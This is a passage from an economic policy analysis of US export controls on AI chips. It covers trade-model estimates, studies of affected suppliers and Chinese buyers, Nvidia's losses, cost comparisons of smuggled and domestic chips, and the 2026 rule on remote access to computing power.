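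At the other extreme, a country can try to buy as much as possible at home. The OECD (2025) estimates that if countries generally did this, world trade would fall by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%. It estimates that individual member countries would lose between 3.2% and 13.1%. According to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*, Canada and the United Kingdom would lose more than 10%, India and China would lose the least, and no country in the model would gain.

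These figures describe localization, though people sometimes cite them against friend-shoring. Localization cuts a country off from friendly states too, so it loses many more suppliers than it would under friend-shoring. It also leaves the country much less protected against disruptions at home, because a country that makes everything itself has no foreign suppliers to fall back on. In the OECD's simulations, localization makes GDP less stable in more than half of the economies. A trusted group would keep more suppliers available to its members, though how many depends on which countries belong to it.

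### Adding security to the model

In all these simulations, a chip used in a missile has the same value as one used in a hospital scanner. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) try to separate military from civilian uses in *Export Controls and the Economics of National Security*. According to Market Business News, they combine the US government's classifications of controlled products and its licensing data with a trade model in which production has both civilian and military uses. They then compare three cases: one where adversaries face no special controls, one where only the United States imposes them, and one where several producing countries impose them together.

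Coordinated controls reduce the targeted countries' imports of controlled products substantially more than American controls alone, which fits Bown's jet-engine example. A large drop in imports doesn't by itself measure safety, because some of the lost imports would have gone to factories that don't make weapons.

Fan and colleagues also estimate that export controls impose substantial costs on exporters. These costs are 15 to 29 log points (roughly 14% to 25%) lower for American sales to members of multilateral control regimes, which are groups of countries that coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods. They are model estimates, not fees or tariffs that exporters pay.

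This is some of the better evidence that trusted status can save money. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) is consistent with it, having found higher trade among regime members from 1965 to 2010. But both groups of customers are buying controlled goods, so this isn't a saving compared with open trade, and the same is true of license exemptions.

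### What chipmakers would lose

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimates what would happen if American chipmakers lost the entire Chinese market, a much broader restriction than any the United States has imposed. The method is mostly multiplication. Worldwide chip sales came to about $631 billion in 2024. China bought 24% of those chips, and American firms supplied 50.7% of what China bought, or about $77 billion, which was nearly a quarter of American chipmakers' total revenue.

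American firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development in 2024. If they kept that share, as ITIF assumes, their research spending would fall by $14 billion, from $56 billion to about $43 billion. Five years after the separation, American firms would be losing $84 billion in annual revenue and $15 billion in research spending, rising to $91 billion and $17 billion after ten years.

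In a milder scenario, restrictions on particular Chinese companies cost American firms 10% of their revenue from China. The firms initially lose about $8 billion in revenue and a little over $1 billion in research spending. This scenario is closer in scale to many real controls, but the 10% is also an assumption.

ITIF assumes that chipmakers in other countries take over the sales American firms lose, in proportion to their current market shares. South Korean firms gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. About $62 billion of the $77 billion therefore goes to companies in places that the United States generally considers friendly, and only $9 billion goes to Chinese companies. On this assumption, China would still get chips, and most of the American loss would be a transfer within a trusted group that included those places.

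If the allies joined the ban, they wouldn't gain those sales and would also lose their existing business in China. By ITIF's figures, China bought at least $46 billion of chips in 2024 from firms that were neither American nor Chinese, even assuming Chinese chipmakers sold all their output domestically. Coordination therefore makes the restriction more effective but turns much of the transfer into a real loss.

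ITIF's most worrying argument is that American firms could fall behind as their research shrinks, but its calculation assumes that lower research spending has no effect on later sales. It puts the firms' share of the world market at 37.8% five years after the separation and 39.5% after ten, compared with 48% without it. The gap narrows because ITIF expects the world market to grow faster than American sales to China would have. If weaker research also lost the firms customers elsewhere, the projected shares after the separation would be too high.

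For AI chips, though, there is good reason to think the losses are overstated. Suppose a manufacturer can make six million chips this year and has orders for seven million, one million of them from China. If the Chinese orders were banned, the manufacturer would lose no sales, because other customers would take the chips, though it might have to accept a slightly lower price. ITIF's method would still count one million lost sales. The supply condition in the American rule on Nvidia's H200 suggests that officials take the possibility of a shortage seriously.

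The job figures need even more caution. ITIF calculates that the industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs, and the rest of the American economy almost 500,000 fewer. It assumes that employment falls in line with revenue and that each chip job supports 5.7 others, and it doesn't deduct people who find other work. Javorcik and colleagues assume that everyone finds another job. The actual loss is presumably in between, and closer to ITIF's estimate in the first year than in the tenth.

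ITIF's supporters include corporations. Its president, Castro (2026), argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that export controls have mainly helped Huawei by convincing Chinese firms that they can't rely on American suppliers. This is relevant to the choice of a full separation as the main scenario, though it doesn't make the multiplication wrong.

### Measuring the lead in computing power

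A government that restricts chips usually wants to stay ahead of a rival, and GDP doesn't measure that lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud firms. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales to China.

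Strict enforcement doubles the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself:

| US computing power in 2030, as a multiple of China's | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

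In both columns of the table, strict enforcement widens the American lead, and it does so far more if Chinese production is slow. But enforcement may itself affect how fast Chinese production grows. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's push for self-reliance. If strict enforcement caused the fast growth, the right comparison would be between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the United States would have a fivefold lead either way. Beijing is already pursuing self-reliance and holding back purchases of American chips, which suggests that much of the growth would happen under both policies. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios.

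ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rented about a fifth of its computing power abroad in November 2026, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models. Closing off that access would be worth about six months of American lead, provided the government enforces the rule. This is hard to compare with a percentage of GDP, because the comparison requires an assumption about what the United States would do with the time.

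### What the models miss

The industries in most trade models are too broad for AI. In the study by Javorcik and colleagues, chips share a category with household appliances, while cloud compute and hosted models fall under services, along with restaurants and hospitals. A ban on renting advanced chips would barely change the results for services, even if it stopped an AI laboratory from training its next model. The data are also from 2018, years before the current demand for AI chips.

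AI also changes faster than these simulations can capture. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Chinese developers have for some time been only about six months behind American ones. A medium-term simulation compares the economy before a restriction with the economy after it has adjusted, and omits the period in between. If a chip shortage lasts nine months and then eases, the two may look nearly identical, even though a small laboratory that has to keep releasing models to raise money could have gone out of business.

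Even a well-measured elasticity can change, because companies respond to the rules they expect as well as the ones in force. *Credibility is Trade Policy* (Steinberg, 2026) attributes this to the large upfront investments that exporting requires. US imports from China nearly quadrupled in the seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, although tariffs hardly changed. Steinberg and his coauthors estimate that the perceived risk of losing low tariffs had fallen from about 60% in the early 1980s to below 10% by the late 1990s. Restrictions on AI chips have often been short-lived or uncertain. A company that expected the Diffusion Framework to disappear within months would have had little reason to build a data center somewhere else because of it.

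The target of a restriction may also become more productive. *When Export Controls Backfire*, a study of the 2019 trade dispute between Japan and South Korea, attributes gains in South Korean productivity and exports to the mere threat of Japanese controls. Such gains reduce the target's losses and increase the losses of the country that imposed the controls. Javorcik and colleagues hold productivity fixed, so their model would not capture either effect.

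The simulations' biggest omission is the benefit of the restrictions. If a restriction prevents a war, a cyberattack or a cutoff of supplies, it shouldn't be compared with the simulation's undisturbed economy, because without the restriction the disaster might have happened. Suppose friend-shoring cost the world 1.3% of GDP every year and completely prevented a disaster that would otherwise happen once every twenty years on average. It would pay for itself if the disaster cost more than 26% of a year's GDP, or more than 52% if friend-shoring prevented only half of such disasters. Trade models don't estimate how often the disaster would happen or what share would be prevented.

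## What records of past export controls show

Company accounts, customs data and share prices show what happened after past export controls, but a control's cost depends on what would have happened without it. Economists usually estimate that from a comparison group. If revenue grows by 3% at firms that a control affects and by 12% at similar firms that it doesn't, they estimate that the control reduced growth by nine percentage points. That estimate also includes the effect of anything else that hurts only the affected firms, so its accuracy depends on the choice of comparison group.

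### What American suppliers lost

BIS publishes lists of foreign organizations to which American firms may not supply certain goods without a license. It usually refuses licenses for organizations on the best-known list, the Entity List. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS listed one of their Chinese customers. It compared them with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The study used company accounts from 2007 to 2022 and compared the firms from three years before a listing to three years after.

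| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

Banks also made fewer term loans to the affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and wanted their money back sooner.

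Over the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than general market movements would explain. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the loss at $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 of them. The total is less certain than the percentage. A loss of $857 million at 2.5% implies an average company value of about $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the average. If their shares fell by less than 2.5%, the total is too high. It also should not be added to the lost revenue, because a loss of market value reflects all the future profit that investors stopped expecting.

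Most importantly for a trusted group, the suppliers didn't replace the customers they lost. Within three years, they had gained no American customers on balance, and the share of their customers in the European Union, or in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia, hadn't risen either. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were on no list, so a rule aimed at named companies began to work like an origin rule. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison firms did, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one or be listed next.

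The main threat to these results is that the affected suppliers already depended more on China. Chinese companies made up 9.4% of their customers, against 5.8% in the comparison group, so a general worsening of relations would have hurt them more even without any BIS listings. Crosignani and colleagues also left 17 of the 156 suppliers out of their main analysis of the accounts, because the first listing of one of their customers was not the one that lowered their share price most. Leaving them out could make the losses look larger. They say including the 17 makes the results noisier but qualitatively the same.

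Controls on exports to Russia seem to have had similar side effects. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) matched export transactions to the product codes that officials use to administer controls. They found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. They then used the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia to measure how controls affect exporters. American firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, but the affected firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

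Losing one market may also reduce a firm's sales to other countries, which could include allies the rule was never meant to affect. The firm may no longer earn enough abroad to pay for its export staff, or its lawyers may become wary of any foreign buyer. The year 2014 is hard to study, though, because the oil price and the rouble both collapsed. Firms that sold to Russia would have suffered anyway, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the comparison firms were equally exposed to the collapse. The collapse wouldn't easily explain lower sales to other countries, unless those countries also depended on oil.

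### Why research spending kept rising

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no evidence that controls cut research at 30 leading chip companies, though lost revenue might be expected to have that effect. Schumacher sorted the companies by what their managers had told investors about the effects of two controls: the listing of Huawei in May 2019 and the broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. He then compared each company's research spending in the two years before a control with the two years after it.

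After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies, while patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose much more at affected companies (68%) than at the others (27%).

The AI boom is a likelier explanation than lost customers for the faster growth in research spending at companies affected by the 2022 controls. The controls covered the chips and equipment that AI data centers need, so these companies were the ones about to profit from the boom. Schumacher gives this as one possible explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. If their research spending would have grown by 80% without the controls, then the controls reduced that growth by 12 percentage points, to 68%, which was still well above the growth at the comparison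 companies. The sample also includes only companies that were in a leading chip-industry share index on September 30, 2024, so it may leave out companies that the controls had badly damaged.

The New York Fed and CSIS studies can therefore both be right. Crosignani and colleagues measured revenue, profit, jobs and loans, but not research spending, and the closest thing they measured, capital investment, didn't fall. Their suppliers came from many industries, while CSIS studied the strongest firms in one. The company accounts in the New York Fed study also end in 2022, just as the boom began. A company can lose 8.6% of its revenue to a control, lay off people in the division that served China, and still raise its research budget because orders from American data centers are growing fast. The CSIS figures are good evidence that the 2022 controls did not stop research at the leading chip companies,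 but we can infer little from them about weaker firms or about what happens when the boom ends. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, cites another study that did find less innovation among American suppliers of controlled products.

Analysts also disagree about whether lost profit is the right thing to measure. Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argued the case against controls in a published exchange. The reply, in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, accepts that firms lose sales but holds that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, a control that costs an American firm 9% of its revenue is worthwhile if it keeps a Chinese rival from reaching the frontier and taking 30% later. That standard is reasonable,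 but the argument then depends on whether controls actually hold the rival back.

### Nvidia's losses and its queue of customers

Nvidia's experience shows that a sudden control can be expensive, and that a seller with enough other customers can recover quickly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had made weaker to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20 chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy, and forecast that the restriction would reduce the next quarter's sales by about $8 billion.

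Yet Nvidia's total revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the charge to $46.7 billion in the next quarter and $57.0 billion in the one after that. Supporters of controls take this as proof that a chip seller with more orders than it can fill can redirect its sales to other buyers.

Nvidia may have lost sales even though its total revenue grew. If it could have made and sold $8 billion of H20 chips on top of everything else, its revenue in the July quarter would have been about 17% higher. The loss was smaller if making them would have displaced chips for other customers. Its size depends on how much spare factory capacity there was, which can't be worked out from total revenue.

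Redirection also works better for chips that haven't been made yet. A company can use next year's factory capacity for a different product, but a finished H20 was designed for buyers who couldn't lawfully get anything better. Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China in the July quarter, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. The size of the original charge suggests that it hadn't expected to find many such customers. Announcing restrictions a year ahead could spare manufacturers much of this waste, but buyers in the excluded country would use the year to stockpile.

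Most of the suppliers in the New York Fed study did not have other customers waiting to buy, which is probably why their losses lasted. A restriction costs the seller little during a shortage and more as the shortage ends, even if the rule stays the same.

The terms for selling Nvidia's stronger H200 chip to China are a compromise between unrestricted sales and a ban. According to Tech Policy Press, the January 2026 conditions limit shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States and impose a 25% tariff on each shipment. The government would collect $250 million on $1 billion of sales. A ban would have produced no revenue for anyone, so the tariff is the better policy on cost alone, but it allows Chinese buyers to get the chip.

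### Where the lost sales went

When one country stops selling a product, other countries may sell it instead. Bonnet and colleagues looked for this in monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024, covering seven exporting economies and 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. They compared exports to China of controlled products with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of chip-related products that the United States had not controlled.

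After the controls, American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. Exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%. The increase took about eight months to appear and then persisted.

American equipment exports to China didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, so European firms may not have taken customers from American ones. China was buying much more equipment in total, and its equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. Some of this increase came from China's long-standing plan to build its own chip industry. Buyers may also have been stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan, under American pressure, brought in their own controls in 2023. The comparison with uncontrolled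 products removes some of these influences, but not the effect of a rush to buy the machines that buyers expected governments to restrict next.

The 21% fall in American chip exports probably leaves out an important part of the effect. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and customs data generally record a chip shipped from Taiwan to China as a Taiwanese export. Taiwan was the only one of the other economies whose exports of chips and equipment both fell. The product categories are also broad, so they mix a few restricted AI chips with many ordinary ones.

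Crosignani and colleagues found a similar pattern in company accounts. When BIS listed a Chinese firm, the revenue of its existing suppliers outside the United States rose, and the effect was stronger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States. *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls* (Sundaram and Richardson 2013) reached much the same conclusion earlier. It compared the United States with other high-technology exporters and found that the others sold more than expected to countries that posed a high security threat. Even so, those countries imported only half as much high technology from the study's ten exporters as would be expected given their economies.

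So partner states have often gained from American export controls, at least until they joined them, much as Rolls-Royce would have gained in Bown's jet-engine example.

### Do members of control regimes trade more?

COCOM, the main Western export control regime of the Cold War, limited sales to communist countries. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Fan and colleagues studied aggregate exports from 1965 to 2010 and found that members of the same regime trade considerably more with each other than nonmembers do. The effect is about as large as that of a preferential trade agreement, though it varies by regime.

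The estimate comes from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and from obstacles such as distance. It measures how much more trade there is between countries that share an export control regime than between countries that don't. An effect as large as that of a trade agreement would be a strong argument for a trusted group if the regime caused it and if the extra trade were new rather than diverted from other countries.

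Regimes could well make trade more efficient. Members can waive some licenses for each other, and the same economists' trade model, published separately, implies lower costs on American sales to regime members. But that saving applies only to controlled goods. If these are 10% of a country's exports to other members, and membership raises trade in them by half, total exports to those members rise by 5%. The estimated effects of trade agreements are often tens of percent. For licensing to explain an effect that large, controlled goods would have to be a very large share of trade, or membership would have to encourage a lot of trade in ordinary goods as well.

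Part of the effect could also be trade diverted from outsiders. Suppose a country exports $100 million each to a fellow member and an outsider. If its exports to the member rise to $150 million and its exports to the outsider don't change, its total exports grow by $50 million. If its exports to the member rise to $120 million and its exports to the outsider fall to $80 million, the total doesn't change. In both cases it now exports 50% more to the member than to the outsider, so an estimate of how much more members trade than nonmembers can't distinguish the two without separate evidence on trade with outsiders.

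The most serious problem is that countries don't join export control regimes at random. The membership dates in the supplemental appendix by Fan, Handley and Limão show that all of COCOM's 17 members except Japan and Australia also belonged to NATO. Spain joined NATO in 1982, COCOM in 1985 and the European Community in 1986. If Spain traded more with France and Germany in the 1990s, the removal of tariffs is a more likely reason than shared export controls. Economists can account for recorded trade agreements and alliances in a gravity model, but they have more trouble accounting for the growing political trust that leads countries to join trade agreements, alliances and export control regimes at around the same time.

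Regimes that include rivals would be a better test of whether membership itself increases trade. Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. If trade between rivals also rose when they joined the same regime, friendship couldn't be the whole explanation. The variation between regimes that Fan and colleagues report might help to settle this. The increase probably comes largely from like-minded countries joining the same regimes, and partly from savings on licenses. Members of a new AI group that are already allies and trade freely probably won't gain as much as they would from another trade agreement.

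### How excluded buyers respond

The most careful evidence on buyers comes from a June 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods that could help its military. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 removed categories.

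The restricted firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their total imports of those products fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. The firms also raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, though only part of the new patenting concerned the controlled technologies.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the related technologies rose by 361%, but from a low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or from about two to about nine a year for every hundred suppliers.

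When BIS chose the 18 products, it considered how useful each was to the military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could get it elsewhere. The firms that imported the restricted products may therefore have been in fields where Chinese research was about to grow quickly anyway. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a similar unrestricted one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The result for suppliers relies on records of who sold to whom in 2014, seven years after the rule began, so some of those suppliers may have won their customers because of the rule.

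Although the restricted firms patented more, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. More research and a smaller business are what one would expect of firms forced to reinvent things they used to buy.

Other governments' restrictions have had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite Alfaro and colleagues (2025), who found that China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and more innovation worldwide in the industries that use rare earths. Restrictions by a larger coalition do more immediate damage. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that after Western countries banned many exports to Russia in 2022, Russian imports of the banned products from those countries fell by 55%, which still left a large amount of trade in place.

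Critics such as Castro say that controls on AI chips strengthen America's competitors, and Huawei can spend its extra revenue on better chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that use of Chinese AI processors is growing and that Chinese equipment makers have gained market share. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. It started from a tiny base, and the AI boom would have brought it customers anyway, but it would surely have sold less if it had been competing with unrestricted Nvidia chips.

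The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank that favors tough controls, replies that China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls began and now has to do it with inferior tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports the claim about timing, noting that China's state chip fund was investing in a leading equipment maker in 2015. It also notes that Chinese firms have progressed furthest in areas with no export controls, but this is weaker evidence because governments tend to control the hardest technologies, where progress would be slow anyway.

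Both sides could be right about different stages of production. A ban on AI chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, but they can use the revenue to expand production only if they can also get chipmaking machines. If they can buy the machines from the Netherlands or Japan, as they could with many in 2023, the ban does help to finance a rival. If they can't, much of the money will go into higher prices and slow attempts to build the machines in China. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. The length of the delay depends largely on the few countries that make the equipment, so the United States has a stronger reason to coordinate with them than with the many partners that only buy chips.

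## What chip and cloud prices show

Current prices show what buyers pay under existing restrictions, including buyers who have to buy from smugglers. But a chip's price means little on its own, because one chip may do several times as much work as another.

### Cost per unit of work

Huawei claims that its Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, does 4-bit arithmetic 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. But the H20's memory delivers data almost three times as fast, and the 950PR uses 1.5 times as much electricity, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). Which chip is better depends on the job. Arithmetic usually limits speed when a model reads a long document, but memory usually limits it when the model writes a reply, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

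A fair comparison divides everything the buyer spends by the useful work the chip does:

cost per unit of work = (purchase price + software conversion + electricity − resale value) ÷ useful work

A chip's useful work is its peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed that real programs reach and by the hours it runs. Memory size also matters, because a model too large for one chip has to be split across several. Software conversion means adapting programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to run on other platforms.

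Resale value is the hardest term to predict. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. At these rates, computing per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so an old chip should lose value fast, though it may not in a shortage. Renting Nvidia's B300 cost 58% more in late November 2026 than a year earlier, according to the index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

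Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and a peak 4-bit speed of 14 petaFLOPS (14 quadrillion operations per second), according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's 8, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). Huawei has been quoting about 250,000 yuan ($37,300) for it.

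Suppose the 950DT matches the 950PR's 1.56 petaFLOPS, draws one kilowatt and needs $5,000 of server equipment per card. The B300 draws about 1.1 kilowatts, and its price already includes a share of the server. Suppose also that both chips run nonstop for four years, with no conversion cost and no resale value. Electricity costs Chinese data centers about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng*.

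| One B300's worth of work | Hardware | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B300, bought lawfully in the United States | $120,000 | $3,500 | $123,500 |
| One smuggled B300 in China | $375,000 | $1,200 | $376,200 |
| Two 950DTs in China, if memory sets the pace | $84,600 | $2,100 | $86,700 |
| Nine 950DTs in China, if arithmetic sets the pace | $380,700 | $9,500 | $390,200 |

How Huawei's chip compares with the B300 on price depends on how many Huawei cards are needed to replace one B300. Huawei's chip looks cheaper than even a lawful B300 for writing replies, but costs about as much as a smuggled one for heavy arithmetic. Training would probably take fewer than nine cards per B300, because the B300 is unusually strong at 4-bit arithmetic and much training uses 8 or 16 bits. If six were enough, the total would fall to about $260,000. But if Huawei's chips reached 30% of their peak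 speed where Nvidia's reached 40%, nine cards would become twelve.

Electricity is less than 3% of the total in every row. The cost of converting software depends much more on the size of the buyer. If ten engineers spend a year on it, at a total cost of $2 million, that adds $2,000 per chip for a buyer replacing the work of 1,000 B300s, but $200,000 per chip for one replacing the work of ten, which is more than the lawful chip costs. *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), from the German finance site finanzen.net, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, so its conversion cost per card must be tiny. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei also wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, which would spare small buyers most of this expense if it succeeds.

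### What smuggled servers cost

Nvidia can't lawfully sell the B300 in China, but resellers there offer it in eight-chip servers. Reporters have collected enough price quotes to trace the price.

| Date | Price in China (yuan) | US price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (the older B200) | 3–3.5 million | – | about 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | 4 million | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
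| June 2026 | over 8 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2–2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6 |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) and the next two from The Standard. The June price is a Financial Times figure. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* compares it with a US price of about $400,000.

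The range in the last row mostly reflects disagreement about the American price. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays South China Morning Post figures of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a similar server in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* describes a shopping trip in Shenzhen by a Washington Post reporter, who used an American price of $500,000 to $600,000. The higher figures are more plausible for late 2026, since American rents for the same chip had risen so much. They would put the ratio at roughly 2.5 to 4.

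American enforcement explains part of the increase. The Standard's sources linked the spring rise to the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. They also cited surging demand from Chinese technology companies, which would have raised prices under any fixed supply. The November rule on remote access can't explain most of the increase, because the price had already reached about 15 million yuan a few months before the rule.

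The extra money isn't all a loss to China either, because much of it goes to smugglers and resellers, many of them in China, and so is partly a transfer within the country. Only the buyers who want the servers most pay it, while others rent or do without. Those who pay also get less for their money, because Nvidia doesn't support these servers. Still, a $3 million server costs as much as renting one continuously for six years in the United States, which suggests that some Chinese firms have no good alternative. One smuggled B300 costs about as much as nine 950DTs with their server equipment. In the example, speed alone can justify that price for heavy arithmetic, but not for writing replies, where two 950DTs would do the same work. Firms that pay it for writing replies presumably do so because of software, networking or Huawei's own shortages.

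### Buyers steered to domestic chips

The Chinese authorities have urged companies to avoid the H20 and are pressing them to replace Nvidia's products with domestic ones. This buyer-side restriction works more through official pressure than through a published ban.

Prices of the favored chips have risen. During 2026 the Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the older 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, which brought its price level with that of Nvidia's B200, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. But ComputerBase, a German technology site, considers even Nvidia's older Hopper chips more powerful than China's latest.

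Some of this comes from steering demand toward a few suppliers. Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) expected that to fall short of demand. But The Standard's sources mainly blame high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce everywhere. Since the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. The American export restriction has therefore raised the cost of China's restriction on its own buyers.

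For the same reason, the B300's American price is the wrong benchmark for the cost of Beijing's policy. If Beijing dropped the policy, Washington would still forbid the sale. The relevant alternative is the best chip the United States would license, such as the H200, but none had reached China by April because the two governments disagreed about the terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the American policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. As Washington permits more sales, Beijing's policy accounts for a larger share of the remaining cost.

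Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China's plentiful energy lets its companies get by with larger numbers of inefficient chips. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US* (2026). In the example, nine 950DTs use about 280,000 more kilowatt-hours over four years than one B300, but the extra electricity costs only $8,300 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. VietTimes attributes the low price partly to the state putting cheap power ahead of company profits, so state-owned utilities may be bearing some of the cost.

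Cheap power therefore makes the domestic chips usable without making them competitive. Even with free electricity, a company doing arithmetic-heavy work would be about $260,000 worse off per B300 replaced than one that could buy at American prices. A subsidy to close that gap would have to pay for chips. For writing replies, the example implies no subsidy is needed, provided Huawei can deliver the chips.

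### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy enough chips rented them abroad. The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, or about 214 B300s (27 servers) counted at their 4-bit speed. Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* quotes an analyst at the ratings agency S&P Global who equates the threshold to about one megawatt of contracted power and expects the rule to cover most data centers.

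An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together. It can't use a middleman either, because the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

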